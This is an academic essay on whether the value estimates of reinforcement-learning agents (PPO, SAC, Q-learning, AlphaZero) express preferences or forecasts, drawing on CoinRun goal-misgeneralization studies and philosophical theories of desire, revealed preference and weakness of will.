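The agent can collect a diamond only with an iron pickaxe, so this critic's estimates depended on whether an object could earn a reward, not just whether it was there. The difference from CoinRun probably comes from the training data. A Crafter agent often finds diamonds before it has the right tool, whereas the CoinRun agents never reached an end wall without a coin.

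In the same study, 69.0% of 10,000 episodes ended with the agent entering lava. This stops the episode without a penalty, while each lost health point reduces the reward by 0.1. Entering lava therefore has an action value of zero and an advantage of −V(s). In 71.84% of the states just before lava entry, the critic's estimate was negative, so entering lava was consistent with it. In the other 28%, the estimate was zero or higher, so it gave lava no advantage over the policy's average. Some of these entries may be accidents or random draws from the policy. When Naderi and colleagues added a penalty of 2 for dying, the behavior disappeared. The episodes used new maps of the usual kind, so they don't test the actor and critic under changed rules.

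An edit can reveal a preference only if the network represents the edited feature. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) examined this in CoinRun by training two programs to decide when the agent should ask an expert for help in levels with moved coins. The program that received the screen image asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it was not. The program that received only the agent's internal features asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was visible and 13.4% when it was not, and tended to ask near ledges instead.

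Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's features do not represent the coin. If the same is true of the features shared by Langosco's actor and critic, the critic's failure to respond to the coin reflects missing information rather than a preference for the wall. But the second program might have relied on ledges because they were an easier cue, even if some information about the coin was available. When Trinh's team used the actor's own uncertainty as the signal, the agent asked for help most often at the far right wall, so the actor was less certain in the place where Langosco's critic gave its highest estimates.

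Mazes would be a better setting for this experiment. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in or near the top right corner of a maze, then moved the cheese. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* analyzes one of these networks and finds eleven channels about halfway through it that track the cheese. In mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged, the agent still reached the cheese 69.1% of the time. Its network clearly represents both places, and an observer can compute the value of every neighboring square. If the actor kept heading for one place while the values peaked at the other, a lack of features for either place could not explain the conflict.

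### Comparing the actor's and critic's rankings

The claim that the actor and critic have different goals would be more convincing if each ranked many outcomes consistently and the two rankings differed. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, measured the actor's half of this comparison. They trained 108 PPO agents to reach objects of particular shapes and colors in mazes, some on one goal and others on two in succession. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first.

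Researchers used part of the results to give each object a score, similar to a chess player's rating. In 89.73% of the held-out pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often. Agents also continued to favor features of their first goal after training on a second. So an actor's choices in new conditions can follow a consistent ranking even though training never required one.

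Brown and Young inferred these rankings from behavior alone. PPO agents have critics too, so a full comparison would also place the agent at the same distance from each object and rank the objects by the critic's value estimates. A consistent ranking that differed from the actor's would be stronger evidence for different goals than one peak in estimated value beside one wall.

### Letting the critic act in new conditions

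One could also let the critic choose the CoinRun agent's moves by one-step lookahead. If the agent went to the end wall and stayed there in many layouts, the critic's estimates would at least define a consistent target. If the agent wandered, there would be little reason to attribute a goal to those estimates.

Such a test could fail because critics that judge states well may still compare actions badly. *How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model?* (2026) studies the value head of a robot-control model. At first, the head scored 0.53 at telling states that led to success from states that led to failure, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. After training on episodes from the robot's own policy, it scored 0.87 to 0.90. Yet its ranking of the candidate actions at a single decision barely correlated with their outcomes, with correlations no larger than 0.05. *VinePPO* (2024) reports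 a similar weakness in language models trained to reason step by step. PPO's value network ranked possible next steps at close to chance for most of training, and its errors were larger in the later, more varied steps.

Elsewhere the critic has proved the better guide. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024) studies offline agents that meet unfamiliar states when they act. The researchers kept the trained critic fixed and adjusted each of the actor's choices slightly in the direction of higher estimated value:

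a ← a + β∇_a Q(s,a)

Here β sets the size of the adjustment. The adjustment raised performance in many of the eight tasks, often by a wide margin, so the critic held useful information that the actor was not using. Part of the gain may come from familiar states, because the same study found that actors often learn too little from their critics even in those states. Unlike the CoinRun critic, the critics in these tasks estimated action values, and the rules stayed the same between training and testing. A critic that improves an actor's choices under those conditions could still make them worse beyond a wall that was always solid during training.

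## What a value estimate represents: a forecast or a preference

Saying that the CoinRun critic values the end wall treats its estimates as preferences. But training only made those estimates better predictions of reward, so they could also be forecasts. An agent that takes the lower-rated action is acting against its preferences if the estimates are preferences, but if they are forecasts, it is only choosing an action it expects to bring less reward.

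Such an agent's preferences might lie in the reward signal, the critic, the policy or, if the agent plans, the search values. Philosophers and economists developed most of the relevant theories of preference for people and animals, and some of these theories fit programs better than others.

### The reward signal

In the philosopher Timothy Schroeder's theory, an organism desires something if it uses representations of that thing to drive reward-based learning (*Desire*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2009). *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2024) retells an example from Schroeder's later work with Nomy Arpaly. Juan, an inexperienced dancer, steps back in sync with his partner, who smiles. If the smile sets off a learning signal in Juan's brain, then he desired the smile, or something it stands for, such as the partner's approval.

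One argument for this answer is that a reward function ranks outcomes before the agent learns anything, and the ranking doesn't change when the agent's policy or expectations do. The ranking also can't be mistaken, because it doesn't predict anything. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* notes that several disciplines treat reward as a numerical stand-in for the immediate worth of a state of affairs.

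The theory fits artificial agents less well than animals. Schroeder's definition requires the learner itself to represent what it desires, but in CoinRun the game program issues the reward when the agent touches the coin, whether or not the agent's network represents coins. Engineers can also switch off reward and learning after training without changing how the agent acts. On a strict reading, the finished agent would then have no desires at all. A review of Schroeder's book *Three Faces of Desire* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* questions a step in his argument that treats "reward" as meaning the same thing in learning theory and everyday speech. In everyday speech, a reward is something a person deserves or has consciously worked for.

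Alex Turner argued in 2022 that reward is not the optimization target of agents trained by policy gradient methods such as PPO. Reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. Suppose someone presses a reward button each time a robot puts trash in a can. The robot's decisions were about trash, so training strengthens its tendency to deal with trash, and the robot need not come to care about the button. Turner's test is to let the agent choose between getting the reward without completing the task and completing the task without getting the reward.

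Others think this covers too few agents. The forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target* cites a reply by the writer Gwern, who holds that many kinds of reinforcement learning algorithms do target reward. R-Max, an algorithm from 2002, is a clear example. It learns one table that predicts the next state and another that predicts the reward, then calculates the total predicted reward of every sequence of actions up to a fixed length and starts on the sequence with the highest total. But planning alone does not guarantee that an agent aims at reward. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* argues that a planning agent is generally trying to do something, but generally not to maximize the reward signal. Whether an agent aims at reward therefore depends on whether it uses predictions of reward to make decisions, which a PPO actor does not need to do.

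### The critic

A critic assigns every state a value on one scale, including states the agent could not have chosen. It also produces its estimate before the outcome, when a preference would have to influence the agent's choice.

Pober uses this point about timing to revise Schroeder's theory. In the revised theory, to desire something is to have a reward system that predicts it will be rewarding. In Pober's examples, Homer remembers loving a chocolate bar as a child, and his mouth waters as he unwraps one, but he finds it too sweet. Marge expects to hate frog legs but loves them. The original theory implies that Homer did not want the chocolate bar and that Marge had wanted something in frog legs all along. Most people would say the opposite, which is what the revised theory implies.

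The main argument is that a desire has to exist before the action it motivates, while reward is received afterwards. In a 1992 experiment by Wolfram Schultz and colleagues, monkeys learned that pressing a lever after a light came on brought them juice. At first their dopamine neurons responded to the juice. After training, the neurons responded to the light, early enough to help cause the press.

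A trained PPO agent's critic also produces its estimate in time, but the estimate has no effect on the action. Pober's argument is about which state motivates action, so it does not favor this critic. It gives much better support to the action values of a Q-learning agent, which determine what the agent does next.

### The forecast objection

Arpaly and Schroeder considered identifying desire with expected reward but rejected this because, they argue, predictions are true or false and desires are neither. A critic's estimates look like predictions by this standard. If the right passage at the junction stopped leading to the prize, training would lower its estimated value from 0.7 toward 0. The agent would have learned something about the passage, but we would have no reason to say it now cared less about the prize.

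The estimate is also a forecast of the agent's own behavior. Butlin (2022) points out in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that an action value depends on the actions the system will choose later. Suppose the agent stands at a door in front of the junction. It can open the door and go on, or take a guaranteed reward of 0.6 and stop. The left passage is still worth 0.5 and the right one 0.7.

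| Later policy at the junction | Value of opening the door | Value of stopping | Higher-rated action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left 90% of the time | 0.52 | 0.60 | Stop |
| Left 50% of the time | 0.60 | 0.60 | Neither |
| Always right | 0.70 | 0.60 | Open the door |

The prize, the passages and the odds are the same in every row, so the change in the agent's later behavior is enough to reverse the critic's ranking. A higher value for stopping may only reflect a correct forecast that the agent will take the wrong turn.

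People face the same problem. In a case that the philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter published in 1986, Professor Procrastinate is asked to review a book. The best course is to accept and write the review, but the professor would accept and never write it, which is worse than declining. An ordinary action value for accepting would be low, because it reflects what the professor would do afterwards. An optimal action value would be high, because it assumes the best behavior afterwards. The two values could differ even if the professor's preferences about book reviews were the same in both calculations.

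The objection is weaker for the last choice in an episode. The values of 0.5 and 0.7 at the junction do not depend on the agent's policy, because the agent makes no further choices. The critic's ranking of right above left there is only a forecast of where the prize is.

Pober replies that a prediction can be a desire if the agent uses it as one. Suppose someone believes that it will be sunny in Boston tomorrow and also wants it to be. The belief and the desire have the same content, but they differ in what the person should do with them. If the morning is gray, the person should give up the belief. If the person had a machine that controlled the weather, the desire would be a reason to turn it on.

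By this standard, a critic's value estimate is both a forecast and a preference during training. The TD error moves the estimate toward the observed outcome, as evidence corrects a belief. The same error moves the actor toward actions with better outcomes, as a desire would. After PPO training ends, the estimate is only a forecast, and no part of the agent uses it to choose actions.

de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, offers a way for an estimate to be fallible and still guide choice as a desire does. On this account of natural minds, a reward signal is evidence about a further quantity, "basic value", that the mind is trying to obtain. The signal relates to value as the image on the retina relates to distance. Someone who wants a doughnut and then reads that it has 600 calories wants it less, without having received any new reward. But in standard reinforcement learning,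 the same number both teaches the agent and defines what it should maximize. A critic's estimate then represents future reward, and there is no further quantity for it to be about unless the designers add one.

### The policy

Revealed-preference theory gives the most direct argument for treating the policy as the agent's preference. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed basing the theory of consumer demand on what people buy, without assumptions about their minds. Philosophers now debate a version that identifies preference with choice. In this version, someone prefers tea to coffee if they do or would choose tea when both are available. By this definition, the junction agent prefers left because it goes left 90% of the time, whatever its critic estimates.

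The theory suits programs in one respect, because an engineer can feed any state to a policy network and read off the probability of each action, while economists have to guess what a person would choose in a situation that never arises. Francesco Guala has argued that preferences, understood as dispositions to choose that depend on beliefs, can belong to committees, animals and robots.

Amartya Sen objects that people sometimes choose out of commitment, knowing that another option would leave them better off. Calling every choice a preference hides the difference between these choices and self-interested ones. Daniel Hausman holds that preferences in economics are total comparative evaluations, which cover everything a person finds relevant to a choice. He objects that choices depend on beliefs as well. In an example of Guala's, Vincent and Tony both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli, though their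 preferences differ. Vincent likes it best, while Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio but wrongly believes that it is closed.

*In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma, 2020) accepts that economists need some facts about the mind to say which options a person is choosing between. For example, Tony chose from a list that did not include Pizza Vesuvio, so the choice does not show that Tony likes it less. On this view, preference itself can still be a pattern in choices. Hausman replies that Tony and Vincent then made different choices, and nobody could tell this by watching them. The problem is smaller for a policy network because an engineer knows exactly what input it received, though the input does not show what the network has worked out from it.

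Hausman also points out that people have preferences about things they cannot choose. A voter wants one candidate to win, although no single voter decides the election. Similarly, a chess program's value head rates the position after an opponent's blunder above the position after a strong reply. The program's policy for its own moves contains no such ranking, because the opponent chooses the reply. A theory that places all preferences in the policy therefore omits the program's preference for the blunder.

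Another objection is that "it went left because it preferred left" explains nothing if preferring left just means going left. Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that an explanation can work by bringing many choices under one pattern, without naming a cause. A habit of turning left at one junction doesn't do this. Brown and Young's mazes show what such a pattern could look like, since one score per object predicted most of an agent's choices between pairs that had not been used to set the scores.

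Such a habit may not amount to wanting anything either. Pober discusses Radioman, a character invented by Warren Quinn, who turns on every radio he sees but gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. Many philosophers still define desire by action, but the more careful definitions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy require more than a fixed response. An organism that desires something must be disposed to do whatever it believes will bring that thing about. If someone blocked the left passage and opened a side door to the same place, an agent that wanted to get there would use the side door, while an agent with only a habit of turning left might walk into the barrier.

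### The search value

A planning agent can pass tests of this kind, which is part of the case for search values. Search values rank the available moves, and the program calculates them just before it chooses. Psychologists test for habit by making a reward worthless after training. A rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants is acting from habit, and *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* discusses the textbook comparison between habits and learning without a model. A PPO agent and its critic would both fail this test, because neither changes without new experience. R-Max would change its plan as soon as someone edited its reward table. AlphaZero falls in between, because if the rules changed to make stalemate a win, the search would use the new result whenever it reached a stalemate, but the value head would keep predicting results under the old rules.

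*Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, a 2026 talk by Butlin, draws a related distinction while discussing what an AI system would need in order to have experiences that feel good or bad. AlphaGo's value network evaluates a possible future position, and this evaluation affects how likely the program is to play toward that position, so Butlin treats the evaluation as a candidate for such an experience. Butlin describes the action values of DQN, a Q-learning program that plays Atari games, as "more like feelings of motivation" because they are the result of the evaluation, not an input to further processing. As a contrast, Butlin gives the example of a person who turns left at a junction because of past conditioning, without evaluating the junction.

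The forecast objection still applies to search values, because they are averages of the value head's forecasts. The policy prior influences which forecasts enter the average.

### Is AlphaGo a utility maximizer?

A discussion on the forum LessWrong began with a puzzle about AlphaGo's design. The person who started it saw the value network as an estimator of expected utility and the policy network as a store of habits, which proposes moves that are normal in a position without considering their consequences. A pure consequentialist would pick the move with the best predicted result, yet AlphaGo's designers had found that the program was stronger with the policy network than without it. The puzzle was whether this showed a problem with consequentialism or just an oddity of AlphaGo.

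The simplest answer was that the policy network saves computation. A program would have to run the value network 361 times to rate every move on an empty Go board, while the policy network covers all the moves in one run. In an example from the AlphaGo paper, the policy network gave the eventual best move a probability of about 35%, more than 100 times what an even spread would give. Another participant noticed that the version without the policy network still used simpler rules to decide where to search, so the experiment had not tested a pure value maximizer.

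A move worth examining may differ from a move worth playing. Suppose a safe move wins half the time. A sacrifice always wins in 20% of similar positions and has a 10% chance of winning in the rest, so it wins 28% of the time on average. A program that had to move at once should play safe. But if a short search can show whether the sacrifice works, the program should examine it first, then play it if it works and play the safe move if it doesn't. It will then win 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60% of the time. The program should therefore give the sacrifice a high share of its search, even though the move's expected value is low.

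In AlphaGo's successors, including KataGo, the policy network learns to predict the share of search visits each move received, not the move's win rate. A high prior on a move with a low value estimate can therefore mean that the move is worth searching, and need not express a preference for playing it. However, these programs usually play the move with the most visits, so the visit shares also reflect which move the search chose. This interpretation does not apply to the original AlphaGo, whose policy network learned to predict the moves of human experts.

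AlphaGo's original value network is an even clearer case of a forecast. It learned from games that a separate policy network had played against itself, and it predicted whether that policy network would win. AlphaGo did not use that policy network to guide its search, so the value estimates were forecasts about a different player, which AlphaGo used in place of forecasts about itself.

AlphaGo as a whole searches for moves that lead to wins. Like any program with limited time, it needs some way to decide which consequences to consider, and it can use learned habits for this while still maximizing expected utility as well as the time allows. The puzzle came from assuming that one component had to be the maximizer.

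### Butlin's account of agency

In the 2022 paper, Butlin also looks at the whole system and how it came to behave as it does. Butlin starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's view that a system acts when it has learned to respond to internal states that track features of its surroundings. Butlin objects that AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, meets this condition because it has learned to output "panda" when its internal state tracks pandas, yet it does not pursue any goal.

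Butlin therefore adds that the learning must be sensitive to instrumental value. The system has to learn to produce outputs because of what they contribute over a whole episode, including their effect on what it encounters next. AlexNet does not qualify as an agent, because its answers do not affect which image comes next. A Q-learning agent qualifies because it can learn to give up an immediate reward to reach a state with a larger one. R-Max, which looks ahead, also qualifies, as do agents that only average the returns that followed each action. Programs that choose repeatedly among options in an unchanging situation generally do not. By that standard, a system that had only ever faced the single choice at the junction would not be an agent.

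Training history matters even when two systems behave identically. Suppose engineers train a second network to copy a reinforcement learning agent's action in every state. Butlin counts the original as an agent, even after its training stops, but not the copy, because the copy was rewarded for matching the original's actions regardless of their consequences. A history of learning from consequences can give a whole system a goal, just as natural selection gives the heart the function of pumping blood.

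This account concerns agency and goals rather than preference, but it counts against reading goals directly from a policy, since the original and the copy have the same policy. It also does not require a critic. AlphaZero's policy head learns by copying visit shares, so on its own it resembles the copy, while the full program of search, play and training learns from consequences. The account does not specify which goal a history produces. For example, the CoinRun agent's training is consistent with either the goal of reaching the coin or the goal of reaching the end of the level.

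### What each answer implies about a disagreement

Suppose an agent's policy favors left while its critic gives right the higher value. What kind of conflict this is depends on where the agent's preferences are:

| Where the preference is | What the disagreement is |
|---|---|
| Reward signal | A failure of learning: the policy or the critic is poorly fitted to what the agent wants |
| Critic | A choice against the agent's preference |
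| Policy | A conflict between the agent's preference and its forecast |
| Search value | Two conflicting inputs to a decision, until the search ends and the program plays a move with a lower search value |

Suppose an agent goes left although its critic estimates more reward on the right. If the policy is the agent's preference, the agent prefers left and forecasts more reward on the right. This need not be irrational, since a person can also prefer a job that they expect to pay less. On this view, the agent cannot consistently choose against its preferences, because whatever it consistently chooses is what it prefers. An agent that acts against its critic's estimates is choosing against its preferences only if those estimates are preferences. That is hard to defend for a PPO critic, because the trained agent would act the same way if the critic were removed.

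## Whether disagreement shows choice to be a separate state

Suppose, for the sake of argument, that an agent's value estimates do express its preferences. A disagreement between those estimates and the agent's actions might then show that choosing is a state of its own. The argument has four premises:

1. The agent's value estimates express, or stand in for, its preferences.
2. A distinct internal state fixes the action.
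3. That state and the value estimates conflict about the same question at the same time.
4. The conflict is not just noise, lag or estimation error.

The conclusion is that choice is a state separate from preference.

Without the second premise, the argument would imply that choice is a separate state even in agents that have no such state. An engineer could change one line of a trained Q-learning program so that it picks the action with the lowest estimate. At the junction, it would then go left every time, although its estimates are 0.5 for left and 0.7 for right. The agent would always act against its estimates, but it would contain only those estimates and a rule for using them to pick an action.

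The third premise rules out changes of mind. In The Brains Blog's *Empirically-Informed Approaches to Weakness of Will*, a discussion among philosophers and psychologists, Nora Heinzelmann describes a diner who knows that overeating will ruin a night's sleep and resolves to skip dessert, but orders it at dinner anyway. If the diner now values the dessert more than the sleep, choice and preference agreed both times, and the preference changed in between. The premise also rules out comparisons between states that concern different questions. A critic's estimate of 0.52 for the junction forecasts reward, while the policy concerns which way to go.

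The fourth premise excludes conflicts that have a more ordinary explanation. An actor may favor an action only because its updates lag behind the critic's, or the critic may be overestimating the value of the alternative.

### Four meanings of "separate"

The conclusion is ambiguous, because two states can be separate in at least four ways:

- They are stored apart if they occupy different parameters or different memory.
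- They are alterable apart if someone can change one and leave the other as it was.
- They are able to conflict if they can rank the same actions in opposite orders.
- One of them has the last word if it fixes the action whatever the other contains.

Two states can be separate in some ways but not in others. Two copies of the same action-value table are stored separately and can be changed separately, but they won't disagree until someone edits one. AlphaZero's policy and value heads share most of their network but can still rank moves differently.

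A disagreement between an agent's policy and its value estimates directly shows only that the two can conflict. Psychologists have to infer from behavior whether choice is a separate state, but an engineer can read a program's code, edit one part and run it again. A PPO agent's designers built it to store its policy separately from its critic's output, so an engineer can learn this without observing a disagreement.

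### The argument applied to four designs

The table shows whether the second, third and fourth premises hold in four designs. Soft actor-critic (SAC) is the example used for actor-critic agents with an entropy bonus.

| | A distinct learned state fixes the action | It conflicts with the values on the same question at the same time | The conflict is more than noise, lag or error |
|---|---|---|---|
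| Q-learning | No | Only in exploratory moves | No |
| PPO | Yes, apart from a random draw | Not directly, because the critic rates states and not actions | Hard to establish |
| SAC | Yes, apart from a random draw | Only if someone runs the critic on other actions | Sometimes |
| AlphaZero with search | Partly: the visit counts depend on both heads | Yes, after a short search | Partly |

A Q-learning agent has no learned state that could conflict with its value estimates. When it explores, a random number determines its action instead, and the resulting action is not the agent's choice in any meaningful sense.

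A PPO agent clearly has a distinct state that governs its actions. But this state's conflict with the critic usually appears only when we compare the critic's values for the states that each action would lead to. In the best-known example, a CoinRun agent ran on past the end wall. Neither its actor nor its critic had training in that situation to correct its outputs, so estimation error is hard to rule out.

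SAC's critic rates actions directly. Once training reaches the optimum, the policy and the action values determine each other, given the temperature, and no conflict remains. Before then, they may disagree only because the actor lags behind the critic. But some actors stay on a lower peak of their critic's estimates even after training has settled. This happened to SAC in the toy problem of *AFU* and to the related TD3 agents that Jain and colleagues studied. Jain's tests showed that the critic had correctly identified better actions that a single actor missed, so the conflict was more than noise, lag or estimation error.

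This case supports the argument best, but it still does not quite satisfy the third premise. A trained actor produces its action without running the critic. The higher estimate for another action is only what the critic would output if given that action. Philosophers similarly distinguish an occurrent judgment, which a person is making now, from a dispositional one, which the person would make if the question came up. In a comment on The Brains Blog, Neil Levy calls it relatively uncontroversial that the two can differ. For example, someone might walk the usual way to work but agree, if asked, that another street is shorter. That person is not acting against a present judgment. The stuck actor resembles this walker because it never compares the two actions.

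AlphaZero compares its options before it moves. In the example with a strong prior for move A, the program stops after 100 simulations with search values of 0.5 for A and 0.6 for B, and it plays A because A has more visits. Both values are in memory at that moment, so the conflict exists when the program chooses.

However, the visit counts that determine the move depend on the values. If B's search value had been 0.8 throughout, B would have overtaken A after about 44 simulations and the program would have played B. So the evaluations help make the choice in the design where the move conflicts with an evaluation the agent actually makes. In PPO, the policy can choose actions without using the evaluations at all, but the agent makes no evaluation that its action could conflict with.

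The four meanings of "separate" give a similarly mixed picture:

| | Stored apart | Alterable apart | Able to conflict | Policy has the last word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | No | Only through random exploration | No |
| PPO | Yes, often with some shared layers | Yes | Yes, by way of a lookahead | Yes |
| SAC | Yes | Yes, but more training pulls the actor back toward the critic | Yes, except at the optimum | Yes |
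| AlphaZero with search | Partly | Yes, but changing either head changes the search | Yes | No, the visit counts do |

Even for one agent, whether choice is separate from value depends on what "separate" means. A fully trained SAC agent stores its policy and its values in different networks, but both encode the same ranking of actions.

### What happens when one part is removed

Deleting a component shows whether it takes part in choosing. A trained PPO agent acts the same after an engineer deletes its critic. AlphaZero's search cannot run without the value head, because it would have no value to back up from an unfinished game.

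An engineer could keep the search running by giving every position the same value. In the formula for the policy that the search approximates, equal search values cancel out and each move's share becomes its prior. The search would then reproduce the policy head's opinion at great expense, except where it reached finished games. Deleting the policy head instead, and giving both moves the same prior, has the opposite effect. With the search values held at 0.5 and 0.6, the formula gives move A these shares:

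| | 100 simulations | 1,600 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Both heads | 74% | 27% |
| Same value for every position | 90% | 90% |
| Same prior for both moves | 32% | 13% |

Removing either head can therefore change which move the program plays. If there were hundreds of legal moves instead of two, the search would also need the prior to avoid dividing its simulations among too many moves.

The deletion test makes the argument's first premise harder to believe, although it seems at first to support the argument by showing that the PPO policy determines the agent's actions without the critic. If the critic held the agent's preferences, an engineer could delete all of them without changing anything the agent would ever do. People do have preferences that never affect their actions, but those preferences would affect them if the opportunity arose. Someone in Boston who wishes for sun, for example,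 would act on that wish if they had a weather machine. No such opportunity would make a trained PPO agent's critic affect its actions, because the agent has no connection through which the critic could do so.

The test is also limited because it measures what a component contributes now and leaves out how the other components developed. For example, PPO's policy acts without the critic, but it was trained through many updates that used the critic's estimates.

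Whether value estimates take part in choosing depends on how engineers connect the policy and value networks, so it can change even when both networks stay the same. *Don't throw away your value model!* (2023) describes a way to generate text with a language model trained by PPO. Developers ordinarily keep only the policy, which picks the next token (a word or part of a word). This method also keeps the value model and runs a tree search before each token, using the policy as the prior and the value model to evaluate the text so far. Deleting the value model would disable this search but would not affect ordinary generation.

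### Other ways to read the disagreement

A rival interpretation is that the policy is a stored summary of past evaluations, much like a habit. A disagreement is then a conflict between old and new evaluations, and involves no separate state of choosing. This fits an actor that needs a hundred updates to agree with its critic's estimates, and an AlphaZero policy head that needs several rounds of training to learn the moves its searches keep finding.

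If the policy is a summary of past evaluations, more training on the same situations should remove the disagreement, but it doesn't when the actor is stuck at a local maximum. This reading is also hard to apply to situations that are new to the agent. The chess positions in which Leela's policy head dropped a winning sacrifice had probably never come up in training, so there were no past evaluations of them to summarize.

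The comparison with human habits is also uncertain. Agnes Moors, another contributor to The Brains Blog, cites a series of five failed attempts to induce habits in people. Moors adds that a behavior can continue after one of its outcomes loses value because it serves another goal. A person who goes on eating when full may be eating to relieve stress. Similarly, an agent that kept running to the right after its coins became worthless could be acting from a fixed habit or trying to reach the end of the level.

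A second reading, which fits AlphaZero better, is that the policy and value heads supply intermediate results and the search completes the calculation. On this reading, a conflict between the heads matters no more than one between the first two measurements in a long series. The chess puzzles support this reading, because the self-play search nearly always recovered the solutions that the policy head had forgotten.

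A completed calculation can still be wrong, as KataGo's long searches sometimes were, so such errors don't count against calling it one calculation. It is harder to decide when the calculation is complete. A search that stops at 100 simulations has already come close to the best policy for the objective that Grill and colleagues identified, with the prior weighted as it is at that point. By that standard the search is finished, even though its move has the lower search value. The reading also doesn't apply to an ordinary PPO agent, which never combines its policy and value outputs after training.

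On a third reading, only the move played is a choice. The policy is a disposition to choose, and the value estimates are information. The junction agent's policy gives left a 90% probability and right 10%, and it is the same whichever way the agent turns on a particular visit. The policy alone therefore doesn't determine the action, so the second premise is strictly true only of deterministic policies.

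This reading avoids calling a move a choice before the program has selected it. Taken literally, though, it leaves no room for a choice that fails, as when a robot selects a torque and its motor jams. The program does briefly hold the selected action in memory before carrying it out, and one could call that state a choice. But the state usually contains only the name of an action, and any conflict it has with the value estimates comes from the policy or the visit counts.

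### Davidson's puzzle about weakness of will

People also seem to freely and intentionally do one thing while judging that another would be better overall, which philosophers call weakness of will, or akrasia. If human weakness of will required a separate state of choosing, similar behavior in a program might be evidence that the program has one too.

Donald Davidson gave the modern puzzle its standard form in 1970. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008) sets out two principles that Davidson found hard to deny. The first is that if people want to do one thing more than another and believe they are free to do either, they will do the one they want more if they intentionally do either. The second is that if people judge that one thing would be better to do than another, they want to do it more. Together the principles seem to imply that nobody intentionally acts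 against their own judgment of what is better, but Davidson was certain that people do.

Davidson's solution depends on the difference between judging that "all things considered, a is better" and judging unconditionally that "a is better". A detective may think that the evidence so far points to a suspect without concluding that the suspect is guilty. In the same way, weak-willed people see that their reasons taken together favor one action but don't conclude unconditionally that it is better. They don't contradict themselves, but they are irrational because they violate a principle of doing what they judge best given all their available reasons.

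Many philosophers think this leaves out real cases. Michael Bratman's character Sam is drinking wine late at night before an early start. Sam says outright that it would be best to stop, not merely that the reasons favor stopping, and keeps drinking.

If we treat a greedy Q-learning agent's value estimates as both its judgments and its wants, it satisfies Davidson's two principles by construction, so it can't be weak-willed. AlphaZero is closer to Davidson's account of weakness of will. Its search values after 100 simulations are a provisional judgment based on limited evidence, and it can play a move that those values don't rank highest.

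The resemblance does not extend to irrationality, because AlphaZero's rule is to play the move with the most visits, and it follows that rule even when another move has a higher search value. If a program were instructed to play the highest-valued move, playing a lower-valued one would break its rule, and its developers would look for a bug.

A PPO agent is further from the human case. R. M. Hare argued that if judgments of what is best had no special connection to action, acting against them would be no odder than judging one stone the roundest and picking up another. This fits a trained PPO agent fairly well, since its critic's estimates have no influence on its next action.

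Despite these differences, akratic action and actor-critic disagreement are similar in that the conflict alone does not show which side is wrong. Some philosophers hold that akratic action can be the more reasonable course. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Huckleberry Finn, who believes he ought to turn in his friend Jim, an escaped slave, but fails to do so. His judgment leaves out his affection for Jim and much else that matters. Likewise, an actor does well to depart from a critic that overrates an unfamiliar action.

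### Holton on choosing without a verdict

Richard Holton comes closest to the view that choice is separate from preference. His lecture handout *Free Will V* (2009) distinguishes deciding that an action is best, which produces a belief, from deciding to do it, which produces an intention. On this view, once the question of what to do has come up, beliefs and desires are not enough to move a person to act, and the person must also choose.

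Holton argues that people need this capacity because they often have several good options and no time to work out which is best, so they must be able to settle on one without judging it best. *The Act of Choice*, an earlier paper of Holton's, distinguishes this kind of choosing from random picking, because people often use abilities that lead them to choose well. Firefighters, for example, can make good decisions without knowing what they are responding to. People can still use the same capacity when they firmly believe one option is best, which is part of what makes akrasia possible.

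AlphaGo's policy network has a similar purpose, sparing the program from evaluating every move. The tic-tac-toe program that Grupen and colleagues trained sometimes favored a winning move while predicting a loss, so a program can also select a good move even when its evaluation is wrong.

But Holton does not count every selection as a choice. Habitual and automatic acts normally involve no choice, because the question of what to do has not come up. A PPO agent turns each observation into an action by the same fixed calculation, without considering alternatives, so by this standard its actions are closer to habits. AlphaZero does consider alternatives under a time limit. However, its evaluations and prior determine the visit counts, whereas Holton holds that a person's earlier beliefs and desires do not determine the choice.

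Holton also separates weakness of will from akrasia. According to Ginet's review of Holton's book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, weakness of will is the unreasonable revision of a resolution because of the temptations the resolution was meant to withstand. A person can be weak in this sense while sincerely judging, at the moment of giving in, that giving in is best. None of the four designs can be weak in this sense, because none forms resolutions. Each selects its next action from its present input or a fresh search.

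### Haas on several systems of evaluation

On The Brains Blog, Julia Haas explains weakness of will without a separate state of choosing. Haas describes three systems that can direct behavior. A hardwired system approaches attractive things and withdraws from unpleasant ones. A habitual system stores the values of actions in familiar situations. A deliberative system works through the consequences of the options. Each system partly evaluates the options and estimates how accurate its evaluation is likely to be. The system with the highest expected accuracy then takes control, even if another system predicts a better outcome.

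Davidson's own example fits this well. Someone in bed remembers not having brushed their teeth, judges that a good night's sleep matters more, and gets up to brush them anyway. With some invented numbers, the two main systems might stand as follows:

| | Value of staying in bed | Value of brushing | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberative system | 0.8 | 0.6 | 70% |
| Habitual system | 0.4 | 0.7 | 90% |

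The habitual system takes control because it is usually reliable in the bathroom routine, and the person gets up. The deliberative system's ranking does not change, so the person acts against a judgment they still hold.

This case is a serious problem for the four-premise argument. A distinct state fixes the action and conflicts with what the person judges at that moment, and the conflict need not be noise or lag. But the state that fixes the action is itself a set of values, so the conflict is between two evaluations. A critic could accept the conflict and still deny that choice is separate from preference.

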